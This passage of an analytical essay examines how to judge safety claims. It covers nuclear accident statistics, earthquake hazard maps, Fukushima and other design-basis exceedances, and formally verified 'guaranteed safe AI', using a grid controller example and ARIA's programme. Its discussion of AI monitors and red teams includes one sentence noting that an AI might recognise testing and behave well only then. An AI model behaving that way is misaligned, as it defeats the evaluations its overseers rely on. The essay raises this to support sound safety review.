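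It is also unclear whether reactors have become safer. Two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000. But if the risk had never changed, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least two of the three happened that early. The study summarised in *Nuclear security* found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list it used.

Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes that the record rules out the industry's calculated accident frequencies with very high confidence, even allowing for differences in safety standards over time and between regions. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, report that George Apostolakis, then a commissioner at the American nuclear regulator, was concerned that such criticism relied on an oversimplified analysis.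 Worldwide statistics combine very different reactors, so they are weak evidence about any one plant. They are a fair test of a claim about reactors in general, though the result depends heavily on which claim is tested.

Vendors now quote much lower accident probabilities. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for the EPR, a French design. Accidents at older reactors cannot directly refute this figure because the EPR is a new design. Operating experience cannot confirm it soon either, because 400 EPRs would have to run for 12,000 years without core damage to support it with 95% confidence.

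Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the Reactor Safety Study's estimate differed from experience because the study left out some causes of accidents. They classify only Fukushima as an accident from a known risk. The study had not considered the poor control-room instruments that contributed to Three Mile Island, and the operators' errors at Chernobyl were outside the scope of risk analyses at the time. By this classification, known risks caused one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's 1 in 20,000. The calculation may have been about right for the causes it included, although classifying three accidents after the event leaves a lot of room for judgment.

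Near misses provide more data. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, recommend using them alongside calculated risk, which they consider weak as an absolute figure. If 40 incidents occurred in 10,000 reactor-years and each had a 5% chance of ending in core damage, they would count as two expected accidents, even if none of them did.

### Error bars and earthquake maps

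Scientists also state ranges for quantities that later measurements can check. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 km per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 16 km per second higher, four times the stated error. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined historical measurements and recommended values of the physical constants and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. Overconfidence therefore occurs among careful experts with no disaster to explain away, as well as among managers under pressure.

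Earthquake hazard maps are harder to judge. A typical map shows, for each place, the strength of shaking that has, for example, a 10% chance of being exceeded within 50 years. In 2012, seismologists Seth Stein, Robert Geller and Mian Liu argued that the maps often fail, because the destructive earthquakes in China in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Japan in 2011 struck areas shown as relatively safe. Thomas Hanks, Gregory Beroza and Shinji Toda defended the method and argued that critics had misunderstood what the maps are meant to show.

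Suppose an earthquake hazard map shows the level of shaking that each place has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years. If the map is correct, about ten of 100 widely separated places should exceed that level in 50 years, and the chance of twenty or more doing so is only 0.2%. A few exceedances therefore don't show that the map is wrong. But neighbouring places shake in the same earthquake, so there are far fewer independent tests than places on the map. A fair test also has to include places where little happened and run long enough to count exceedances.

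### Did we just pick the failures?

Investigators examined the 787 battery's failure rate only because the batteries failed. Among thousands of safety claims, a few correct ones will be followed by very unlikely failures, and those make the news. Jones similarly complains that the reports on both shuttle accidents made the causes seem obvious in hindsight.

A reviewer can allow for selection by asking how many similar claims could have attracted attention. If there were 1,000 correct claims like Boeing's, the chance that at least one would look this bad is about 1%, or 5% on the more generous count of batteries. For the managers' shuttle figure, the chance is about 0.1%. Selection is therefore a poor explanation for either result. It is a much better explanation for the reactor result, which had a 4% chance if the calculations were correct. Among ten correct claims, there is a 34% chance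 that at least one would produce a result that unlikely. Excluding Fukushima, which prompted many of the comparisons, leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least that many is 17%.

Some comparisons avoid the problem because someone fixed the prediction or the sample in advance:

- After Challenger, a study for NASA put the risk at 1 in 78 per flight. Over the next 110 flights that figure predicts 1.4 losses, and there was one. The managers' old figure gave only about a 1 in 900 chance of any loss in those flights.
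- A bank that counts breaches of its daily VaR includes the quiet days as well as the bad ones.
- Henrion and Fischhoff looked at series of measurements of the same constants, not only at famous mistakes.

Estimates for projects that did not end in disaster sometimes overstated the risk. Jones reports that a NASA analysis gave Apollo less than a 5% chance of success, and that the agency's head stopped such work because he feared the numbers would do harm. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and brought them all home. The analysis was probably too pessimistic, though awareness of the danger may also have made the engineers more careful.

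### When the calculation itself may be wrong

No record can test a claim that an experiment has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. As with any very small calculated risk, the main danger may be that the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

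P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of an accident if its argument is sound. If that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and an accident would then have a one in 1,000 chance of happening, the overall risk is just over one in a million.

An assurance can fail because of a flaw in the theory, the model built from it, or the calculations. In 1954 an American nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

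A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. One study used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of an American particle collider producing a dangerous form of matter was less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Even if an error left only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, that would add 3 in a billion to the risk, more than the original estimate.

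Ord and colleagues address the objection that uncertainty could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. They reply that when the stated risk is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. They also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million.

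The weakest part of the argument is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for a collider. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. After they corrected for this, the upper limit they calculated for the risk was even lower.

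In ordinary engineering, there is often an estimate of the risk if an assurance is wrong. Suppose a reviewer had given NASA's managers a 90% chance of being right about the shuttle, and used Feynman's figure of 1 in 50 for mature rockets if they were wrong. Without knowing anything about O-rings, the reviewer could have estimated the risk at about 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 500 per flight, which is 200 times the managers' figure.

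A second argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes would be unable to lose their electric charge. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes, which would have destroyed dense stars that we can still see. If each argument has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a million, but a mistaken theory shared by all three could make them all wrong at once.

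## What happens just past the design limit?

A stated probability can be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, as the shuttle managers' figure was, so a reviewer also needs to know what happens if an excluded event occurs. Events at Fukushima Daiichi exceeded the plant's design basis twice on March 11, 2011. The earthquake shook three of the reactor buildings up to about 25% harder than the design earthquake, and the safety systems kept working. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later and rose to more than twice the design height, and three reactors melted down.

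The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* argues that shaking 25% beyond the design basis would not disable a plant's safety systems. That is probably right, although workers had not finished inspecting Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami arrived, and flooding and radiation later kept inspectors out of some basements.

### Gradual damage and cliff edges

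Suppose two plants have the same design water level, and each has ten cooling pumps but needs only three. At the first plant, the pumps are at different heights, and each extra half metre of water stops one more. At the second, all ten are in one basement, behind a doorway whose sill is 1 m above the design level.

| Water above the design level | Pumps lost at the first plant | Pumps lost at the second plant |
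|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 m | 2 | 10 |
| 3.9 m | 7 | 10 |
| 4.1 m | 8 | 10 |

The second plant has a cliff edge at 1 m, where a few more centimetres of water take it from no damage to no cooling. If water passes the design level once in 1,000 years on average, and floods become ten times rarer with each further 2 m, the first plant loses its cooling once in 100,000 years and the second once in about 3,200. Both meet the same design basis, and the second has the better record in small floods, so its operating history does not reveal the cliff edge.

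For earthquakes, engineers use a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a component fails at each level of shaking. A common form is

P(failure at load a) = Φ(ln(a / A) / β)

where Φ is the normal probability used in the copula formula, A is the load at which failure is as likely as not, and β expresses the spread in the component's possible strength. If A is three times the design load and β is 0.4, the chance of failure is 0.3% at the design load, 1.4% at 1.25 times that load and 16% at twice. If β is only 0.05, the chance is about 0.01% at 2.5 times the design load and 97% at 3.3 times, which is a cliff edge. Flooding often behaves like this, because a motor stays dry until water comes over the sill. Steel usually gives way more gradually under shaking because it can bend a long way before it breaks.

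### Four plants and one tsunami

The 2011 tsunami reached three other plants on the same coast that had been running when the earthquake struck, and none of them had a meltdown.

| Plant | Site height | Design tsunami | Water in 2011 | Power that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 14.8 m | 13.6 m | 13 m | One of five grid lines, three generators |
| Fukushima Daini | 12 m | 5.2 m | 6.5–9 m | One grid line, at least one generator |
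| Tokai Daini | 8 m | 4.9 m | 5–5.5 m | No grid line, all generators but one |
| Fukushima Daiichi, units 1–4 | 10 m | 5.7 m | 13–15 m | No grid line, no usable generator |
| Fukushima Daiichi, units 5–6 | 13 m | 5.7 m | 13–15 m | No grid line, one generator |

The water heights are estimates. For Fukushima Daini, the American Nuclear Society gives 6.5 to 7 m, Nuclear Engineering International gives 7 to 8 m, and TEPCO (2011) calculated about 9 m from a simulation that matched the flood marks. All three exceed the design height.

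Onagawa was the nuclear plant closest to the earthquake. According to Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues*, a former executive of its owner had insisted on building on much higher ground than people thought necessary. By 2011 the owner had also raised the design tsunami to 13.6 m, so the water stayed within the design basis and Onagawa didn't test what happens beyond it. Luck also played a part, because the earthquake lowered the coast by about a metre and left the site less than a metre above the water. Some seawater still got into a basement and stopped two of the five generators.

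The 2011 tsunami exceeded Fukushima Daini's design limit. The ground there was higher than even the largest estimate of the wave's height, but water ran up the southern end of the site and stood 2 to 3 m deep beside one reactor. A reviewer who compared only those two heights would have expected the plant to stay dry. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes how workers replaced damaged motors and laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable, mostly within 36 hours. They could do this because one grid line still powered the control-room instruments.

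Keeping that line was mostly luck. Of the 18 grid lines in service at the four plants, 16 failed. If each line had an independent one-in-nine chance of surviving, a plant with three lines in service, like Fukushima Daini, would have only about a 30% chance of keeping at least one. The workers were skilled, but their job would have been much harder without instruments, as it was for their colleagues at Fukushima Daiichi.

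At Tokai Daini, the owner had recently raised the wall around the seawater pumps to 6.1 m, which was high enough to hold back the wave. But one section had not been fully sealed, and water got in and stopped a pump that cooled one of the generators. The owner had added the extra height deliberately as margin, but the timing was lucky, because the wall would have been lower if the same tsunami had come a few years earlier.

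Units 5 and 6 at Fukushima Daiichi survived the tsunami that destroyed the neighbouring units. They stood 3 m higher, and one of their generators was air-cooled, so it didn't need the flooded seawater pumps. Its switchboard also stayed dry. That generator powered the cooling for both reactors. It helped that both had already shut down for inspection and were producing much less heat.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and North Anna

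In July 2007, a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant, on Japan's west coast. Instruments at the base of Unit 1 recorded about 680 gal, roughly 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. The design had allowed for 273 gal there. A transformer caught fire and a little radioactive water leaked into the sea, but the reactors shut down and stayed cool.

The buildings held because their designers had not relied on the earthquake calculation alone. Japanese rules also required the most important structures to withstand a steady sideways force three times the one set for ordinary buildings, and the designers kept the stresses well below the level at which steel breaks.

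On August 23, 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake shook the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia beyond its design limit. The peak acceleration was about 0.26 g, while the plant's structures on rock were designed for 0.12 g. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment, although several casks of spent fuel, each weighing more than 100 tons, had slid a few inches.

The strong shaking at North Anna lasted only about three seconds and consisted largely of fast vibrations. In a steady vibration of frequency f, the ground moves each way by a distance equal to its peak acceleration divided by (2πf)². At 0.26 g, that is about 0.6 mm at 10 Hz but 16 mm at 2 Hz. Fast shaking therefore bends a large building much less than slow shaking with the same peak acceleration. Although the measured acceleration was twice the design value, the load that mattered to the buildings was less than twice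 what they were designed for.

The American Nuclear Society reasoned that American plants are safe from a combination like Fukushima's because their designs allow for the worst natural events of the past 10,000 years. North Anna shows that this reasoning is too confident, though it doesn't show that the 10,000-year estimates are generally wrong. If each of about 65 American sites had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an earthquake exceeding its design basis, the chance of at least one such earthquake in 40 years would be about 23%.

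An event that exceeds the design limit without causing an accident can also lead to useful changes elsewhere. After the 2007 earthquake, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could inject water into the reactors. The National Research Council found that both helped the operators in 2011. It was puzzled that TEPCO acted on the new earthquake evidence but only called for more studies after its 2008 tsunami calculations.

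### Stress tests and portable pumps

In March 2011, European Union leaders called for stress tests of the EU's nuclear plants. The owners had to estimate how large an earthquake or flood would disable each safety function and make fuel damage unavoidable, and to identify any cliff edges before that point. They also had to assume that the grid, backup generators and normal cooling water had failed, whatever the cause, and calculate how long operators would have before the fuel was damaged. National regulators reviewed the answers, then experts from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports.

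Estimating where a plant will fail is more useful than checking it against its design basis again, because the estimate can reveal a cheap repair. In the example with ten pumps, moving only three pumps to 4 m above the design level could make the second plant match the first. But the estimate depends on the model used, and few owners could test it.

The United States concentrated on restoring cooling after other equipment fails. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned orders issued after Fukushima into a general rule. Operators must plan for losing all alternating current and normal access to cooling water at the same time. They must keep the reactor and spent fuel cool and protect the containment, then bring in outside help for as long as necessary. Plants therefore keep portable pumps, generators and hoses, and the industry has shared stores in Memphis and Phoenix.

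The main strength of this approach is that nobody has to predict what causes the blackout. Its weakness is that eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires "reasonable" protection for the backup equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's design basis. A plant with a 6 m design flood could comply by storing its portable pumps at 7 m, and a 9 m flood would then disable both the installed pumps and the portable ones. Many plants may store them more safely, but a reviewer has to check where they are and whether workers can connect them in time when there is debris on the roads.

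### What the NRC proposed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's aircraft assessment rule requires designers of new reactors to analyse the crash of a large airliner, a beyond-design-basis event. In December 2025 the NRC proposed an expiry date for the rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

The larger licensing proposal of July 2026 would allow less conservative analysis of rare events. Its new definitions would be mandatory for future applications and optional for existing plants. The NRC chose to sort events by how often they begin because sorting complete accident sequences would usually require a full risk assessment, an extra burden on applicants. That is a reasonable aim, but the frequency of an event doesn't show whether there is a cliff edge just beyond the design limit. Waves of about the same height hit Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi,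 but Onagawa shut down safely while three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down.

Another part of the NRC's draft guidance would require equipment to withstand rarer hazards if its failure would do more harm. This is a sensible way to spend money on safety margin, provided that reviewers also consider what happens when one flood disables many items that seem unimportant individually.

### What margin costs and what it can't do

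Margin is expensive. The European Commission estimated in 2012 that improvements after the stress tests would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor. The NRC expects its whole July 2026 package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion, although only part of that comes from relaxing safety analyses. Requiring large margins everywhere would leave less money for the weak points that matter most.

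Some measures are much cheaper than others. The National Research Council points out that building walls to protect Fukushima Daiichi from a 10 m wave might have meant rebuilding the harbour front, whereas TEPCO could have sealed doorways, raised the switchboards or put spare equipment on higher ground with less disruption. Even if water had got in, these steps could have given operators more time.

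The size of a margin is also usually uncertain. For a reactor building, engineers estimate A and β in the fragility formula from calculations, tests on individual parts and experience in past earthquakes. Surviving one exceedance is only modest evidence of great strength. With β = 0.4, a component that typically fails at three times its design load has an 84% chance of surviving twice that load, while one that typically fails at twice the load has a 50% chance. A single survival therefore raises the odds that a component is the stronger kind by a factor of only 1.7. The engineers who trusted the Crater formula to be conservative had a similar problem, since they had never measured how conservative it was for large debris.

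The strength that let Fukushima Daiichi withstand the earthquake did not keep water out of its basements, and strengthening a building against one hazard can even make it more vulnerable to another. A thicker concrete roof protects better against a falling object, but it is also heavier. Under the same acceleration, doubling the roof's mass doubles the sideways force it puts on the walls in an earthquake.

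## Judging an AI safety guarantee stated relative to a world model

Engineers can use calculations to estimate how much load a reactor building will bear. Developers of AI systems mostly rely on running tests and fixing the faults they find, which sets no firm limit on how often a system will fail in untested situations. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that the most safety-critical AI systems should instead come with a quantitative guarantee.

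### What the certificate asserts

The proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also define these terms formally. A policy π is the rule the AI system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed and done so far. Given the state of the world and an action, the world model m returns a set of probability distributions for what happens next. The set can contain one distribution, or many if the modellers are unsure. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of π and m, and the verifier calculates or bounds ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

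Suppose a company offers the operator of a regional power grid an AI controller that adjusts power stations and batteries every four seconds. Here ψ(π, m) is the probability of a year without a blackout, and the operator requires at least 0.999. The certificate is then a claim that if the grid behaves like m, this version of the controller has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a blackout in a year.

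Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The verifier can't check this because its only inputs are π and m, so someone has to compare m with the real grid.

One way to build such a proof is with a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive while the grid is safe and zero at the edge of safety. A grid's alternating current normally runs at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz), and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. If automatic equipment starts cutting off customers at 49 Hz, h could be the frequency minus 49. The controller must then ensure that

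dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a constant. With α = 0.4 per second, the frequency may fall by up to 0.2 Hz per second when it is at 49.5 Hz, but by only 0.04 Hz per second at 49.1 Hz. It can approach 49 Hz but never cross it. The verifier checks this for every state in m, using m's equations for how fast the frequency falls. If the real frequency falls faster, the proof is still valid in m, but customers may lose power.

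In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann accepts that a conventional proof for a neural network controlling a grid may not be feasible. She thinks training a network to find a function like h is promising, since checking a candidate takes much less work than finding one.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If m is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The grid controller takes about 7.9 million steps a year. Even if ε is one in a billion, model error could add 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a blackout, eight times the figure in the certificate. To confirm such a small ε with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 380 years without a model error. The formula is pessimistic because it counts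 every error as a blackout. Most errors would probably be harmless, but the certificate doesn't show how many.

### The reviewer's questions for the grid controller

Power grids are a favourable case for this kind of guarantee. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that operators already plan for bad conditions instead of average days, and keep the grid within fixed limits when any of a list of credible failures occurs.

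The worst events are chosen from that list, which might include the loss of the largest power station or of any one power line. The reviewer should ask for the list with a reason for every exclusion, then have the company rerun the verifier with the largest excluded events added. For example, the list may treat two lines on the same pylons as separate failures, although one storm can bring down both. A verifier can examine every combination of listed events, but this does not add missing events to the list, as was also true of the earthquake sources for Fukushima Daiichi.

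A table listing the tested range of each input would show where the world model m goes beyond the measurements. Operators avoid running a grid close to collapse, so they will have few measurements of those conditions. Recordings of past disturbances help fill this gap, as do staged tests in which the operator deliberately disconnects a power station.

Simulators can also leave out whole kinds of behavior. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), an AI controller tries its actions in a simulated copy of the grid, and the software reverses any plan that fails to improve matters. The simulator is a power-flow solver, which calculates only steady voltages and flows, so it would not show an oscillation in the seconds after a fault. According to *Power System CBFs* (2026), earlier barrier methods gave no formal guarantee for the full grid equations. Another method has verified a standard 30-node test grid without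 simplifying it, but a national grid has thousands of nodes.

Engineers can look for missing dynamics by connecting real batteries and their electronics to a simulated grid and investigating any movement that m did not predict. They may have to do this without the manufacturers' help. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) warns that manufacturers may keep their control software secret and that grid operators may be unwilling to model customers' devices.

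To assess shared failures, the reviewer needs a list of what the devices have in common, such as their maker, software version and communications network. Batteries that run the same software are like emergency generators with one fuel supply, because a single fault can stop them all. The company can rerun the verifier with each shared item failing everywhere at once.

The reviewer should also ask when the data behind each probability was collected. Five years of records have a 77% chance of missing a storm that comes once in 20 years on average, so the company should recalculate with the longest weather record available. Nobody can wait 1,000 years to check the blackout figure, but m also implies how often smaller disturbances happen. If m predicts 120 independent dips below 49.8 Hz in a year and the grid has 180, m is almost certainly wrong. A good match would be weaker evidence for the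 blackout figure, because blackouts may have different causes from small dips.

Conditions on the grid will change after approval. When a power station fails, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

50 × P / (2 × E) Hz per second

where P is the lost power and E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. Wind and solar farms usually add little to E, so it shrinks as they replace heavy turbines. Losing 1 gigawatt when E is 120 gigawatt-seconds leaves about 4.8 seconds before the frequency reaches 49 Hz, if nothing responds. When E is 60, it leaves 2.4 seconds. A controller that needs three seconds is safe on the first grid and unsafe on the second.

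The operator therefore needs to log changes to the grid and check each one against the assumptions in m. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This only helps if someone also updates m, because repeating the proof with an old model would give the same answer.

It also matters whether anything is searching for the model's errors. If the company trained the controller in m, training will tend to find any error that makes a risky action look better than it is. Engineers can run the finished controller in a second model, built by a different team from different data. If the yearly blackout risk is 0.1% in m and 2% in the second model, they need to find out why. A red team, hired to attack the system, should also try to cause a blackout, and it should have the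 certificate and its assumptions because a real attacker might.

The proof covers π, but the grid runs π on a computer that receives measurements over a network. The company should list all the proof's assumptions, as the seL4 project does. Here, they include the accuracy of the sensors and the longest delay. Engineers can test the delay assumption by holding back measurements until the controller fails. The operator must also be able to confirm that the installed controller is the one in the certificate. Ammann says methods for confirming this need further work when a proof passes between organisations.

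To see what happens past the limit, the company can simulate losing 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 gigawatts and plot how many customers lose power each time. A sudden jump marks a cliff edge. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that operators can't always shut down a safety-critical system, so it needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The operator could test the backup by switching to it without warning in a drill, and could rehearse restarting part of the grid from a complete shutdown.

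### Can anyone build a good enough model?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objects that with the three-part proposal "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." The developers still have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they worked directly on what could go wrong and why.

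The historical cases support his objection. At Fukushima Daiichi and Tacoma Narrows, the failures came from what the calculations left out. Moving the problem into a written model can still be useful, because outsiders can challenge the model, as they could challenge JSCE's published source list. Listing threats directly can also leave out something important, as a world model can. The designers at Tacoma Narrows would probably not have listed twisting.

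Hatfield-Dodds takes as his example a proposal for DNA synthesis machines that prove their products safe for humans, and says biologists know far too little for this. He is surely right about a proof covering every possible sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a narrower guarantee, that a machine can't make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic, but the list of pathogens works like a design basis, and a dangerous sequence missing from it is an exceedance.

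The two sides disagree less about human behaviour than they appear to. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct." The difficulty of modelling people matters less for a power grid than for a chatbot, because a grid operator needs to know the total demand of a million customers, while a chatbot's safety can depend on what one person does with its advice.

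Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that safety can't be inferred from predictive accuracy alone. Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that predicting what usually happens differs from knowing what would happen if someone changed the conditions. For example, suppose a grid operator always runs spare generators on stormy days and so has few blackouts then. A model trained on those records could correctly predict few blackouts in storms and still be useless for deciding whether to switch the spare generators off.

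Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict their effects. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to success, while a guarantee has to cover all of them. For example, the program that beat KataGo at Go found one weakness and did not need to play well in general.

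Proponents also hope that AI will write much of the world model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested this on games and open-ended situations. Of 135 AI-written models of games, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The game models tended to include features that the games did not have, and most models of open-ended situations left out features they were expected to include. An exact match is a strict test, since some differences are harmless. But the mechanical checks are little help in finding the harmful differences, because they passed almost every game model.

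There is also evidence that better models make engineering safer. Dalrymple and colleagues say that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too. Engineers also gained much of that understanding from bridges that fell, and learning about the most dangerous AI systems that way would be unacceptable.

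### Cautious models, monitors and open assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about accuracy by arguing that a model can be conservative without being exact. The model could allow any demand from 27 to 33 gigawatts, rather than forecast 30, and require the controller to cope with every value in that range. For human behaviour, they would list what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and verify safety in each case.

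The logic is sound, but someone still has to show that the real value will stay inside the range. JSCE and LTCM both allowed for ranges that were too narrow. A range can also be so wide that no controller will pass, for example if m allows every customer to turn on every appliance at once.

Proponents also rely on monitoring. Ammann's programme is developing tools that compare incoming observations with the world model and flag any mismatch. The guarantee holds only if the world model matches reality, and the monitor checks that condition, so some critics' objection that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless is weak.

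A monitor is useful only if there is enough time to respond and a safe state to move to. Air France 447's computers detected the faulty speed readings and LTCM saw its losses every day, but detection prevented neither failure. On a grid whose frequency can fall to 49 Hz in 2.4 seconds, the backup has to be automatic, and it must not depend on the sensors or software that have just failed.

The proponents' best argument is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A regulator can question a written assumption, but not a hidden choice like the one at Hamaoka. Writing an assumption down doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, though, as TEPCO's long wait for JSCE showed. How explicit the assumptions are also depends on the kind of model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5, and a trained black-box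 simulator, at level 1, would reveal few of its assumptions.

### Where the comparison with older engineering is weak

The historical cases may make AI guarantees look easier than they are. Modelling the weather doesn't change it, but an AI system can change the world its model describes. If the grid controller makes electricity cheap at 3 a.m., owners of electric cars will start charging then, and earlier demand data will no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume that such changes will happen. The closest precedent is LTCM, whose success attracted imitators. An AI system, unlike an O-ring, might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

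In other ways the cases may make AI guarantees look harder than they are. The 1966 tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi was a single number, whereas a world model can include a range of possibilities, all of which the verifier can check. Engineers can also correct software much faster than they can rebuild a seawall. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that learns rules by exploring simple puzzle environments and proves theorems from those rules. When a prediction fails, the system's developers can trace the error to a particular rule and explore further. They have shown this only where each action has an immediate, visible result, and a power grid's rare failures give no such feedback.

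A quick correction can introduce a new fault, as the A320 software update apparently did, so each revision needs a new proof. Proofs are becoming easier to produce: Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. This progress makes it easier to check π against m but does much less to show that m fits the world.

### How ARIA's programme changed

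The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started and Ammann now directs. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, with grid balancing as an example. One project ARIA funded, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

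In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and made cybersecurity its first priority, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects were to finish as scheduled.

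In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change: international agreement on a gatekeeper system had become less likely. She also writes that as proof becomes more automatic, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions," and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Her concern fits the record of verified software, where most of the faults lay outside the proved code.

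ARIA gave other reasons for the move to cybersecurity, so the move does not show that a guarantee for a grid is impossible. But software is an easier test of the idea, because a program is already precisely defined and engineers have less of the physical world to model. Hatfield-Dodds's main doubt will therefore take longer to test. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices and a way for data centres to help steady the grid's frequency. It does not describe either as a proof of safety.

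ARIA opened a new call for proposals on September 4, 2026, and planned to notify the first applicants on November 30. A later version of its *Safeguarded AI* says that teams will build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and that a red team will attack each system. If the red team records which assumption each successful attack broke, reviewers can see how often attacks break a stated assumption and how often they break one that nobody had written down.
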